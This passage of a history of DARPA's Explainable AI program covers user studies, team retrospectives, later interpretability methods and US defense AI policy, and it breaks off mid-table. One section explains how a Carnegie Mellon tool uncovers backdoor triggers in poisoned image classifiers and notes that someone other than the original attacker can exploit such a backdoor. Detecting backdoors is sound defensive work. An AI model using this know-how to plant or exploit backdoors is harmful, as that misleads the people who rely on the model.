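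The rule also has exceptions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people an AI's answers with explanations produced by either people or software. Participants found the heat maps made by people more helpful than those made by software, but participants who trusted the AI and its explanations more did worse at the task. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer makes the error harder to catch. An explanation therefore helps people catch a mistake if it exposes the weak evidence behind the answer, as when SRI's system contradicted itself on related questions.

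Turek adds that explanations are particularly valuable in rare or unusual situations. The closest published evidence is Charles River's study of flawed helpers, but their failures were not rare.

**The effort of reading explanations can hurt performance.** Oregon State, SRI and Texas A&M saw signs of this in their studies. Charles River ruled out explanations during play because its agents were too complex, and had people study the explanations between games instead. However, the Oregon State group with the most to read gave the best descriptions of the agent.

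UCLA's scout game and the Dallas team's work on first impressions both suggest that measurements can change over time. A single questionnaire at the end of a session would miss such changes. SRI's study of which questions a system answers well avoided this problem by collecting a new ranking after every four trials, for a total of 25 rankings.

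## From 2021: how participants judged the results

DARPA never tested the eleven systems on a shared problem, so the results alone cannot show which approach worked best. In 2021 several teams published assessments of their own work in *Applied AI Letters*, and the psychologists kept publishing their conclusions until 2023. They were all judging work that DARPA had paid for, so their admissions of failure are more convincing than their praise.

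The table shows what each group thought had limited its explanations, or the field's, and what it wanted to change.

| Group | Main obstacle | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics | Agents with no consistent behavior to explain, and users with stubborn wrong ideas about them | Build explainability into training, and adapt explanations to each user |
| Oregon State | Users who had to invent their own way of studying an agent | Treat explanation as teaching, and give users a procedure |
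| PARC | Missions with too many combinations of choices | Explain before the user decides |
| Raytheon BBN | Explanations that users could only look at | Let users edit an explanation, and have the system act on the edits |
| Psychology team | Systems designed without a model of how people learn | Study the users' work first, and let users explore the system |

### The managers' success stories

Turek, the program's manager, gave the most favorable account. In his July 2021 briefing, he presented takeaways from the user studies and four technical successes: Guided Zoom's gains in accuracy, the Rutgers team's example-based explanations of chest X-rays, Berkeley's car that takes advice, and a Carnegie Mellon tool for inspecting "poisoned" classifiers.

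A poisoned classifier has a hidden backdoor. It works normally until a trigger that an attacker chose, such as a small colored patch, appears in an image, and then it gives a wrong answer. Carnegie Mellon's tool helps a person look for the trigger:

1. The program alters images until the classifier changes its answer. With a poisoned classifier, the alterations can reveal roughly what the trigger looks like.
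2. The user picks out a suspicious color or crops a suspicious shape.
3. The user adds it to other images. If the classifier gets those wrong too, the user has confirmed the backdoor.

The work helped people outperform automated detectors. It also showed that an attack doesn't need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the same backdoor.

This practical benefit is for people who inspect models, and Guided Zoom's experiments involved no users. DARPA's call had focused instead on analysts and operators who cannot change the system they use. Turek's briefing lists a wider audience that includes developers, testers and regulators, and two of his four successes fit that audience better than the original one.

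The evidence about end users is weaker. According to Turek's slide on the X-ray study, radiologists could predict the classifier's answer better than they could identify the condition. But the heat maps revealed much of that answer, so predicting it was probably the easier task.

### No explanation suits everyone

Developers and psychologists agreed that no single kind of explanation works for all users and situations. Druce and colleagues concluded from their disappointing first StarCraft II study that a good explanation depends on the user's technical training, how much time they have, and how deeply they need to understand the system. Oregon State reached the same view from the uneven results of its tank game.

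Charles River added a technical reason, which is that an explanation has to use concepts the user understands, and these are often not the system's inputs. Suppose a vision system fails to detect a pedestrian. A helpful explanation might be that it would have succeeded if the pedestrian had worn brighter clothes, but the system's only inputs are pixels. Changing some pixels and describing the result as a change of clothes can give a false answer. CAMEL's causal models avoid this by using variables that people understand, but somebody has to choose those variables again for each new task.

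The psychologists focused on what users need. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues write that experts can prefer less detail because they can fill in the causal links, which other people may need spelled out. Contrasting good and bad behavior may help only people who already know what the system normally does. People who train others to use a system need to know how it fails and misleads users as much as how it works.

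This agreement is hard to apply because a developer would need to know which explanation suits which user, and none of the retrospectives offers a tested rule for choosing. DARPA had wanted the psychology team to produce a computational model that would make such predictions.

All the groups also accepted that developers must study people to find out whether an explanation works. Several of the most important findings would not have come from inspecting software. For example, Druce and colleagues describe a helper that simply attacked the nearest enemy. Players credited it with goals, beliefs and tactics, and one was sure it went after "the biggest guy".

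### Better models or better teaching

The groups disagreed about what the program had lacked. Charles River thought part of the problem was in the agents. Its agent for the video game Amidar had memorized moves, so there was nothing meaningful to tell users about why it made them, and better teaching could not have fixed that.

The team had mostly added explanations to finished systems. For future work, it suggests giving agents inputs that people understand instead of raw images, changing their architecture, or adding a training penalty for being hard to explain. The program's measurement problem complicates the last idea. A training algorithm has to calculate the penalty repeatedly, but the measures DARPA trusted most came from experiments on people. The team would need an automatic score that reliably predicts the results of those experiments.

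Oregon State had nearly the opposite experience. Its StarCraft II agent chose each move by searching a tree of possible futures, and the full tree was a complete and accurate account of the decision. In Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, the researchers recall that the difficulty was making a huge tree understandable. People using a display the researchers had refined over several versions still missed most of the agent's known faults. A better algorithm for extracting reasons would not have helped much, because the tree already contained them.

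The team concluded that using an explanation is a kind of learning, and that developers should design explanations as educators design lessons. The goal of the lesson therefore determines how to test it. In the tank game, people who saw both kinds of explanation gave the best descriptions of the agent but were no better at predicting its moves, so whether the explanations worked depends on whether they were meant to help people interpret the agent or predict it.

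Dodge and colleagues also report that each question in the review prompted a different kind of thought. When they asked what should happen next, 71 of the 122 codes they assigned to the answers were for remarks about what the agent could do. When they asked what people would change, 56 of 114 were for how to get a different result. This supports their claim that the questions broadened people's thinking, though the questions invited those answers. They also rated participants on a scale of learning that educators use, and all but one reached the top level. That is weak evidence for the procedure, because everyone in that part of the research used it.

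Raytheon BBN's team looked to interaction for a solution. According to an early version of its retrospective, the team changed direction because many of the program's teams were getting better results when users could interact with explanations. Ferguson and colleagues hope for what they call "deep tasking", in which an agent knows both its objective and the reasons for it, and a person can change its plan by editing the explanation. They consider this critical for more autonomous systems, but their experiments on it were preliminary. Interaction had also produced mixed results elsewhere in the program, as with SRI's attention maps, which users could redraw.

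PARC's experience with drone missions doesn't fit either diagnosis neatly. Stefik and colleagues point out that combinatorial problems are hard for users, for machine learning and for the design of user studies. They propose to remedy this by explaining before the decision, which means no longer trying to teach users to judge the drones by themselves.

The psychologists thought the field had the wrong priorities. In *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues write that it had focused primarily on algorithms. The program included a small test of an explanation written by people instead of software, the EQUAS team's short list of rules about when its question-answering system fails. Gary Klein of the psychology team suggested the idea. The list improved users' predictions by only 2.5 percentage points, but it took very little work to write.

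The evidence supports both sides because the teams had different problems. Charles River's first agent needed a better model, and Oregon State's second agent needed better teaching. An outside review, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Zietz, Weinhold and Pannasch, 2025), suggests that the psychologists' complaint still applied. It found that evaluations were still rather technical and paid too little attention to users' needs. Pannasch works in engineering psychology, so the review comes partly from the psychologists' side of the argument.

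### What tutoring systems had already taught

Clancey had been skeptical while DARPA's program was still running. At a 2019 panel, he called Apple's and Netflix's programs "primitive" compared with the best expert systems of the 1970s. The MYCIN group had used MYCIN's explanations every day to improve its own medical models. He acknowledged that DARPA had recognized the problem, but asked whether the new methods' explanations would be understandable and useful.

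Clancey made a more specific criticism in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Clancey and Hoffman, 2021). He and Hoffman compare the program with earlier work on intelligent tutoring systems, software that teaches a subject and adapts to the student, such as Clancey's own GUIDON. They argue that researchers in that field had already learned a great deal about explanation and found many of the same challenges.

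The 2023 article by Hoffman, Miller and colleagues lists lessons from tutoring systems, expert systems and software assistants of the 1970s and 1980s. Several of them reappeared in DARPA's program:

- Users need to know how a system works in general as well as why it gave one answer.
- They need the reason behind a procedure, as Swartout's medical students did.
- They must be able to test an explanation and explore where the system stops working.
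- They misread explanations, so the system needs a dialogue to correct them.
- One mistake can lead to another until the user can no longer recover, a problem the article calls "tangled errors".
- Help can annoy people instead of helping them.

A tutoring system handles such problems with a model of how people learn and a plan for teaching them. In an invented example using PARC's drones, a user keeps choosing the drone with the shorter route. The tutor infers that the user is ignoring altitude, so it presents a mission in which the routes are equally long but one drone flies into a ridge. If the user chooses correctly, the tutor moves on; otherwise it tries another contrast.

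Most of the program's systems did not adapt to what a user had understood. Rutgers came close in one respect, because Bayesian teaching uses a model of a learner to choose examples. However, its experiments used the same simulated learner for every participant and did not change the examples when a participant guessed wrong.

The psychologists call the usual approach "spoon feeding", in which the system generates and delivers an explanation, the user understands it, and performance improves. Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022), in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads*, argue that research on how people reason shows that this model is limited. They propose abduction instead, in which users form and test their own hypotheses about the system. The 2023 article attributes the older model to computer science, but that model closely resembles the steps that Hoffman's own team published in 2018 as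 a guide to measurement. The criticism therefore applies partly to the psychologists, although they had already written in 2018 that explaining was an interaction.

They also question whether people use the explanations they receive. The 2023 article cites an experiment on nutrition choices in which some participants saw an AI's explanation but not its recommendation. These participants made better decisions and learned more than those who saw the recommendation, with or without the explanation. This suggests that software could follow PARC's advice to explain before the decision, without encouraging users to accept its answer passively, by withholding the recommendation. For example, a drone operator might see the ridge marked on the map but not which drone the software recommends.

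The comparison with tutoring is limited because the program's teams often lacked a correct account of what a neural network was doing, whereas an arithmetic tutor knows the right answers and the common mistakes. Without such an account, good teaching could make users confident in a false explanation.

### How much rigor is enough

The psychologists wanted better evidence about users, and also thought many developers were running the wrong kind of study. Hoffman reported a web search covering 2018 to 2021, during the program. Only 28 reports included examples of machine-generated explanations, and only 6 measured how well people and the AI performed together with different types of explanation. The search probably missed some work, because SRI's image game, Texas A&M's news experiment and the Dallas team's cooking videos would alone account for about half of the six.

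Hoffman also found faults in how researchers designed and reported their studies. Some studies left out the instructions given to participants or lacked proper controls. Others had too many conditions, hypotheses and questionnaires, or relied on results of "marginal significance". The psychology team's own validation of its satisfaction scale also relied on marginally significant results.

Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *“Minimum Necessary Rigor” in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, argue that tests must be efficient as well as convincing, and that some rules of laboratory research don't suit the testing of prototypes. The team had given concrete advice a year earlier. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, recommend, among other things, that project teams should:

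- Study what the work demands of people before the project starts, ideally before the sponsor announces the program.
- Spend up to an hour on a "premortem", in which team members list reasons why the project might fail.
- Include experienced operators among the participants, and test the system in realistic work with all its complications.
- Run small studies of specific hypotheses instead of one large experiment.
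- Treat statistical tests as a way to explore the data, and ask experts whether an improvement matters in practice.

DARPA's program departed from much of this. Its call for proposals described an analyst and an operator but cited no study of their work. Most of the program's participants took part unsupervised.

The advice on sample size is the most debatable. Hoffman and colleagues write that if 10 participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. But if an explanation improves performance for 70 percent of people, there is a 15 percent chance that no more than half of a sample of 10 will improve, and the developers might abandon a useful design. If the explanation does nothing, so that each person is equally likely to do better or worse, there is a 17 percent chance that at least 7 of the 10 will improve anyway. Ten people are enough to expose a serious failure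 or a very large benefit, but too few to choose between two reasonable designs. The EQUAS team needed about 400 people to detect the effect of its written rules, although Hoffman and colleagues could reply that the effect, a gain of 2.5 points, is too small to matter to an operator.

Their best example of a simple study concerns AWACS, a US Air Force radar plane. Researchers found 40 problems with the operators' displays, redesigned the workstation and tested it on 18 operators. With no separate control group, they compared the results with earlier records. The operators performed notably better with the new displays, despite having about five hours of practice on them and hundreds on the old ones. Practice could not explain the gain because it favored the old displays. A study this simple is safe only when the factors it leaves uncontrolled work against the new system. In Charles River's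 final StarCraft II study, practice instead favored the explanations, because they came last.

The psychologists also wanted a high standard for practical value. One person they interviewed would refuse to use an AI system that he could not understand within ten trials. Another would welcome a new tool only if people succeeded at 85 percent of the key tasks on first use. These are individual opinions, but they conflict with the view of explanation as education, because lessons take time, and Oregon State's filled a two-hour session.

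## 2021 to 2026: what later research took up

Shared authors, credited methods and reused questionnaires are better evidence of the program's influence than similar ideas, because DARPA's program made the term XAI so common that almost any later paper on explanation could seem to derive from it. By that standard, the program's influence is clearest in research on the units inside neural networks and in questionnaires about explanations.

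### From naming units to editing facts

Network Dissection, which labels a unit in an image network with the concept that best matches its activity, came out just before the program began, so the idea was not DARPA's. But David Bau's group extended it as part of the EQUAS team by switching units off and on and by editing the rules of an image generator.

Bau then turned to language models. In 2022 he, Kevin Meng and two colleagues introduced ROME, a method that finds where a language model stores a fact and then changes the fact. *AND* (2024), a paper on interpreting audio networks, lists it alongside Network Dissection among methods that study neurons. ROME finds the fact by intervening in the model:

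1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The program records the activity in every layer.
2. The program adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and the prediction fails.
3. The program repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activity at a single point. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that point matters for the fact.

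To edit the fact, the researchers treat one layer's weights, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the subject) into a value (what the model associates with it). To store a new value v, they replace W with

W + (v − W k) uᵀ

where u is a vector for which u · k = 1. Given the key k, the new weights produce W k + (v − W k), which is v. For another subject with key k′, the output changes by (v − W k) × (u · k′). If u · k′ is 0.02, to take an invented value, that subject receives 2 percent of the change. The method therefore chooses u to keep these products small for typical keys. The same kind of update had changed the rules of the image generator, so ROME descends directly from work that the EQUAS team did during the program.

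Other researchers automated the naming of units. Network Dissection could only choose from a fixed list of concepts that people had marked in images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which Bau and his EQUAS colleague Antonio Torralba co-wrote, introduced MILAN, a system that writes a phrase for each unit. MILAN looks at the image regions that activate the unit most and picks the description d with the highest value of

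log p(d | regions) − λ × log p(d)

The second term penalizes phrases that would fit almost anything. In an invented example with λ = 1, "animal" has a probability of 0.40 given the regions and 0.20 in general, while "dog's nose" has 0.10 and 0.01. The scores are log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 and log(0.10/0.01) = 2.30, so MILAN chooses "dog's nose". Berkeley's model was also rewarded for writing distinctive sentences about birds, but this is only a resemblance.

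*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Tuomas Oikarinen and Lily Weng, removed the need for labeled concepts. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to score how well each word fits each image, then names each unit after the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activity. Both this paper and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) credit Network Dissection as the first work to inspect every neuron automatically.

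In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had one language model write explanations of the neurons in another. *AND* mentions this work in the same survey of methods but does not trace it to Network Dissection, so the OpenAI work may resemble Network Dissection simply because both address the same problem.

This research still matches parts of a network to concepts, and ROME also kept the practice of testing a claim by changing the network. But the work is mostly no longer aimed at the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes its present uses as correcting a model's mistakes, detecting harmful requests and steering a model's behavior, which are all jobs for developers. Even during the program, few experiments on users had tested explanations built from named units, so the change of audience was smaller than it sounds. Someone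 who knows the model also needs to check the labels. MILAN is itself a black box, and its creators call its descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

### The satisfaction scale in use

Researchers still use the psychology team's satisfaction scale, often in small studies. For *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues gave all eight items to 20 people who had tried a tool for building and explaining models without programming. Answers were reasonably consistent across items (0.74 on a measure where 0.7 is the usual minimum). Novices gave higher ratings than machine-learning experts, who wanted more detail, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.082). *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the scale alongside a questionnaire about trust in automation.

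Citation counts miss some uses of the scale. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, reproduces seven of the scale's items almost word for word but attributes them to a different framework.

Researchers have also used the scale to study explanations written by language models. *MetaExplainer* (2025) took satisfaction, trust and curiosity from the psychology team's list of measures and surveyed 20 students and researchers who worked with AI. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scale for a robot guide dog that explains its movements in eight words or fewer, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Participants gave the highest ratings when the robot mentioned both obstacles and its planned path, at moderate intervals. More satisfied participants also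 trusted the robot more, but everyone filled in both questionnaires after each walk, so a general liking for the robot could have raised both scores. Only 2 of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks.

In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) had a language model, rather than people, rate explanations on seven of the items. The model played three kinds of user, and its average ratings were about 4 out of 5. Hoffman and colleagues had defined satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. A simulated user's score is at best a prediction of that feeling, and Corrales and colleagues plan to check it against real people.

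These studies show that the scale is still in use, but not what share of the field uses it. It also has competitors, including a newer questionnaire presented in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), which treats Hoffman's scales and the ten-item System Causability Scale as the most prominent earlier work. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that the System Causability Scale is becoming more widely used. Some studies of language-model explanations use other instruments instead. *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025) used a general user-experience questionnaire, and *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025) used 24 statements from another scale.

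Later research gave less support to the psychology team's trust questionnaire, whose claim to reliability rested on its similarity to established scales. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used established scale on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The scale is supposed to measure one thing, but the answers separated into two, trust and distrust. Similarity to an established scale is therefore weak evidence that the team's questionnaire is reliable.

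### Old problems with new explanations

People can like an explanation without becoming better able to judge the system, a problem that ran through the program's own studies and that changing the questionnaire does not solve. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts from seven situations, including credit risk and factory inspection, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. The study did not test what participants had understood or whether the predictions deserved more trust.

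The text also went beyond explaining the charts, because the researchers had instructed the language model to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. The text about a faulty circuit board ended with the claim that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That sentence could increase a reader's trust in the system without helping them understand the heat map.

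*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) goes further and defends explanations that don't describe the model. The researchers interviewed 10 people about how they spot fake product reviews, then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its answers using those cues. In a comparison by 166 people, these explanations did better than highlighted words from a conventional classifier. The paper argues that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an answer. Berkeley's team had defended its "justifications" on similar grounds. But ChatGPT classified every review in the test correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive reason for a wrong answer, which is the case where unfaithful explanations do the most harm.

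### Fewer than one paper in a hundred

DARPA made every team test its explanations on people. To find out how many other researchers do so, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. They searched Scopus, a large database of papers, in stages:

| Stage | Papers |
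|---|---|
| Title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 |
| Title or abstract also mentions human testing, such as "user evaluation" | 253 |
| On topic after reading | 237 |
| Tested the explanation method on people | 128 |

Three people scored each paper in the final set. The 128 papers are 54 percent of those on topic but only 0.7 percent of all the papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that Suh had expected 30 or 40 percent.

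The figure of 0.7 percent is probably much too low. The second search required a word such as "human" or "user" directly before a word such as "test", "trial" or "feedback". The list did not include "participants" or "user study", probably the most common phrase for such an experiment, so the search could easily have excluded a paper with a large user study before anyone read it. Smaller reviews, in which people read every paper, found more testing, though still in a minority of papers. Suh and colleagues cite one of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites another of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations, in which 21 percent had done so. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at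 7 percent.

Many of the tests that did take place were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and some used only two or three experts. Others only asked people whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained obvious errors. At the conference where the team presented its results, a disability studies researcher described a similar habit of testing tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds. The guide-dog study mostly did this.

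The review shows that the most demanding requirement of DARPA's program did not become normal practice. Cost is a likely reason, since DARPA paid for its teams' experiments and most researchers have no such sponsor. The review can't measure the program's influence, because it does not mention the program or compare papers from before and after it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) cites Gunning and Aha for a definition of XAI as research on explaining a model's predictions. That definition is narrower than the program's purpose because it leaves out the user, whose understanding and trust were the original goal.

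### The case for moving beyond XAI

In 2026, Afroogh and 48 coauthors urged the field to abandon the goal that DARPA had set. They object to explaining a complex model after the fact to help users decide how far to trust it. They argue that such explanations often fail to describe the model, encourage people to rely on wrong answers, and have helped developers more than users. They also describe LIME as a technique that DARPA funded, but LIME came out before the program, and DARPA's call for proposals cites it as existing work.

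Much of their evidence agrees with the program's results, but one of their examples is weaker than it looks. They report that diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when 457 clinicians used a biased AI with explanations. Jabbour and colleagues, who ran that experiment, found that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the biased AI gave no explanations, so the bias caused the drop and the explanations failed to correct it.

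Afroogh and colleagues also claim that the goal is logically impossible. Their argument concerns a black box, M₁, and a simpler model, M₂, that explains it. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was already understandable and needs no explainer. If M₂ doesn't match, someone needs a third model to explain how the two differ, then a fourth, and so on without end.

Neither half of the argument is convincing. A complete and readable M₂ wouldn't be superfluous, because people would use it to understand M₁. An incomplete M₂ doesn't require an M₃, because researchers can measure where M₂ goes wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to several of the program's systems. For instance, Oregon State's reward bars showed the actual numbers that the agent added up to choose its move.

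The paper proposes replacing XAI with a system in which experts in each field test and certify AI systems, as regulators do with drugs. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully knowing how it works. Users would rely on a certified system because they trust the experts. Developers would still use research on how models work internally, including work that builds on Network Dissection. Weng, who coauthored *CLIP-Dissect*, is one of the signatories.

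Certification would help a buyer choose a system. It would help DARPA's analyst less, because an analyst who knows that a system is right 95 percent of the time still cannot tell whether it is wrong about the video on the screen. The operator has the same difficulty and may face conditions that no tester foresaw.

Other critics accept the goal but want a different method. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* notes that different explainers give conflicting explanations of the same model, and recommends neural networks that people can interpret by design. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of explicit assumptions about cause and effect. Paterakis and colleagues propose explaining the whole process, from the data to the quality checks, and using language-model agents to adapt the explanation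 to each user. Afroogh and colleagues object that better interfaces can't fix a bad foundation, and that an unfaithful explanation approved by experts is only "expert-endorsed misinformation".

The strongest reply to the central argument, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), came before the 2026 paper. It accepts that a simplified explanation is partly false, but points out that the same is true of much good science. Physicists learn a great deal from models without friction because they know what they have left out. An explanation can work the same way if its users know where it is false.

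In the rent model from the start of this history, for example, the rule "each extra square meter adds 20 dollars" is true for a two-bedroom apartment up to 62 square meters and false beyond that. A tenant who knows the limit can use the rule safely without a third model, but one who doesn't will overestimate the rent of every larger apartment. For a large neural network, usually nobody can state the limit so precisely. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* concedes that such explanations come without performance guarantees, so most users lack the knowledge its defense depends on.

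## 2019 to 2026: what the US defense department took up

DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense, so the program's analysts and operators would have been department personnel. While the teams were still running their experiments, the department was deciding what to require of the AI systems it used.

### The five principles

In 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to propose ethical principles for AI. The board consulted more than 100 experts over 15 months and received almost 200 pages of public comments. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) proposed five principles, and the department adopted them with some changes in February 2020. The final wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020):

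- **Responsible.** Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how the department developed it and of how it operates. Methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
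- **Reliable.** Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses.
- **Governable.** A system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Traceability, the principle that sounds closest to the program's goal, requires records of how a system was built and tested, not explanations of its individual decisions. Suppose software alerts an analyst to a video of two trucks being loaded. If the system is traceable, someone can find out which version of the model raised the alert, what footage it was trained on and how often it was wrong in testing, even if nobody can say what in the video triggered the alert. Oregon State's tank agent displayed the numbers behind every move, but it would still have failed the principle if the team had kept no records of its training.

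The board had proposed that "technical experts" should have this understanding. The department changed the phrase to "relevant personnel", which can include analysts and operators. It did not say who counts as relevant or how much understanding is appropriate.

For traceability, the supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* suggests "datasheets" that record where training data came from, similar "model cards" for trained models, and logs of who used a system and why. It also suggests reviewing a system's behavior after a deployment and regularly testing it with hypothetical cases. These last two ideas resemble Oregon State's reviews and Charles River's altered games, but a footnote says the board chose the word "traceable" to match the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019.

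The supporting document mentions DARPA's program under reliability. The board describes explainability as one possible way to verify a system, which means checking that it meets its specification. The document cites the program as a sign of the department's commitment to the field but reports none of the program's results, although the first-phase evaluation report had come out five months earlier. The board also thought the need for explanation should depend on the mission, and that a system may need little or no assurance if no one's life, well-being or property is at risk.

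In the same passage, the board said that understanding the logic behind a recommendation was critical to developing trust, at least in the near term. DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, which sometimes means trusting a system less. The board came closer to that idea when it discussed responsibility. It compared a commander's decision to use an AI system with informed consent, and argued that commanders and operators can be held responsible only if they have training and adequate information about the system's behavior.

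Neither the board's shorter main document nor the department's 2020 announcement names the program. The board knew about DARPA's work and shared its concern, but these documents don't show that the program's findings shaped the principles.

### From principles to a toolkit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the watchdog agency that serves Congress, describes how the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set six priorities for putting them into practice. The department later defined the goal of one priority, "warfighter trust", as "justified confidence" among operators, which is close to DARPA's appropriate trust. The methods it listed for achieving this were mainly training, testing, monitoring and measures of an algorithm's confidence.

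The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. It divided the six priorities into 64 tasks, assigned them to offices across the department, and put the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in charge. According to GAO, the strategy was based on the idea that responsible AI builds trust, overcomes hesitancy and so speeds adoption. DARPA had given Congress a similar reason for funding research on explainable AI.

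One product of the strategy was a set of online assessments and tools, announced in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). Using the toolkit is voluntary. A project team answers questions about its system in an assessment called SHIELD, which identifies risks and links to tools for dealing with them.

Slides in the Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* put explainability tools in a technical category, along with software that detects biased data, and put traceability under documentation, with data cards and model cards. A team could therefore produce all the traceability documents without using an explanation method. The department's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 open-source tools. It states that a listing is not an endorsement and that staff still need the usual approval to use a tool.

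The office added a version of the toolkit for generative AI in December 2024 and described it in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Johnson (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI, presented the toolkit in September 2025 under the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". By then it had a rapid-deployment version that showed only the most essential questions.

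### The policy in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy under the department's new name, the Department of War. In a passage on "clarifying" responsible AI, the memo (Department of War, 2026) bars the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memo also tells the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

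The memo neither names nor repeals the 2020 principles. A later CDAO page about the toolkit calls them the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so they outlasted the department's change of name. In October 2026, GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them.

The memo's main theme is speed. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The department is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

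That schedule makes it harder for users to build an accurate mental model. An operator might spend two months learning that a system is unreliable at night, then receive a new model that fails in fog instead. The psychology team had warned that an explanation can go out of date when a system keeps learning, and replacing the whole model has the same effect. Software can generate new heat maps or written reasons in minutes, but testing whether they help people takes much longer.

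The department has also fallen behind on its earlier plans. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for them had filled 3 of its 10 positions as of February. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address staffing. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials say that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

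In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the office in charge, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office. The order changes no existing regulations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. But when the office redesigned its website, it removed details of its priorities and structure, and by late November it listed only its top two officials.

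### Heat maps for testers

The program's influence is easier to follow in software. DARPA required a toolkit as the program's last deliverable, which became XAITK, the Explainable AI Toolkit. It collects contributions from different teams, such as Charles River's software for counterfactual explanations. Kitware, a company on the Berkeley team, developed the part that produces heat maps. This part puts several methods, including RISE, into a common format, so a tester can apply them to a new model without rewriting each one.

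Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO effort that develops software for testing AI models across the department. Kitware contributes XAITK and a second package, the Natural Robustness Toolkit. JATIC is partly meant to help put the ethical principles into practice, which makes it one link between the program's work and the department's policy.

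An invented example shows what a tester might do with the heat maps. A model finds vehicles in aerial photographs, and it has mistaken a shipping container beside a road for a truck. The tester wants to know why. RISE needs a score for each partly hidden image, but an object detector returns a set of labeled boxes. A version of RISE for detectors therefore checks how well the original detection survives. In simplified form, the score for each masked image is

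score = overlap with the original box × similarity to the original label

for whichever new box gives the highest result. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Suppose the tester's software hides three parts of the photograph in turn:

| Hidden part | Overlap | Similarity of label | Score |
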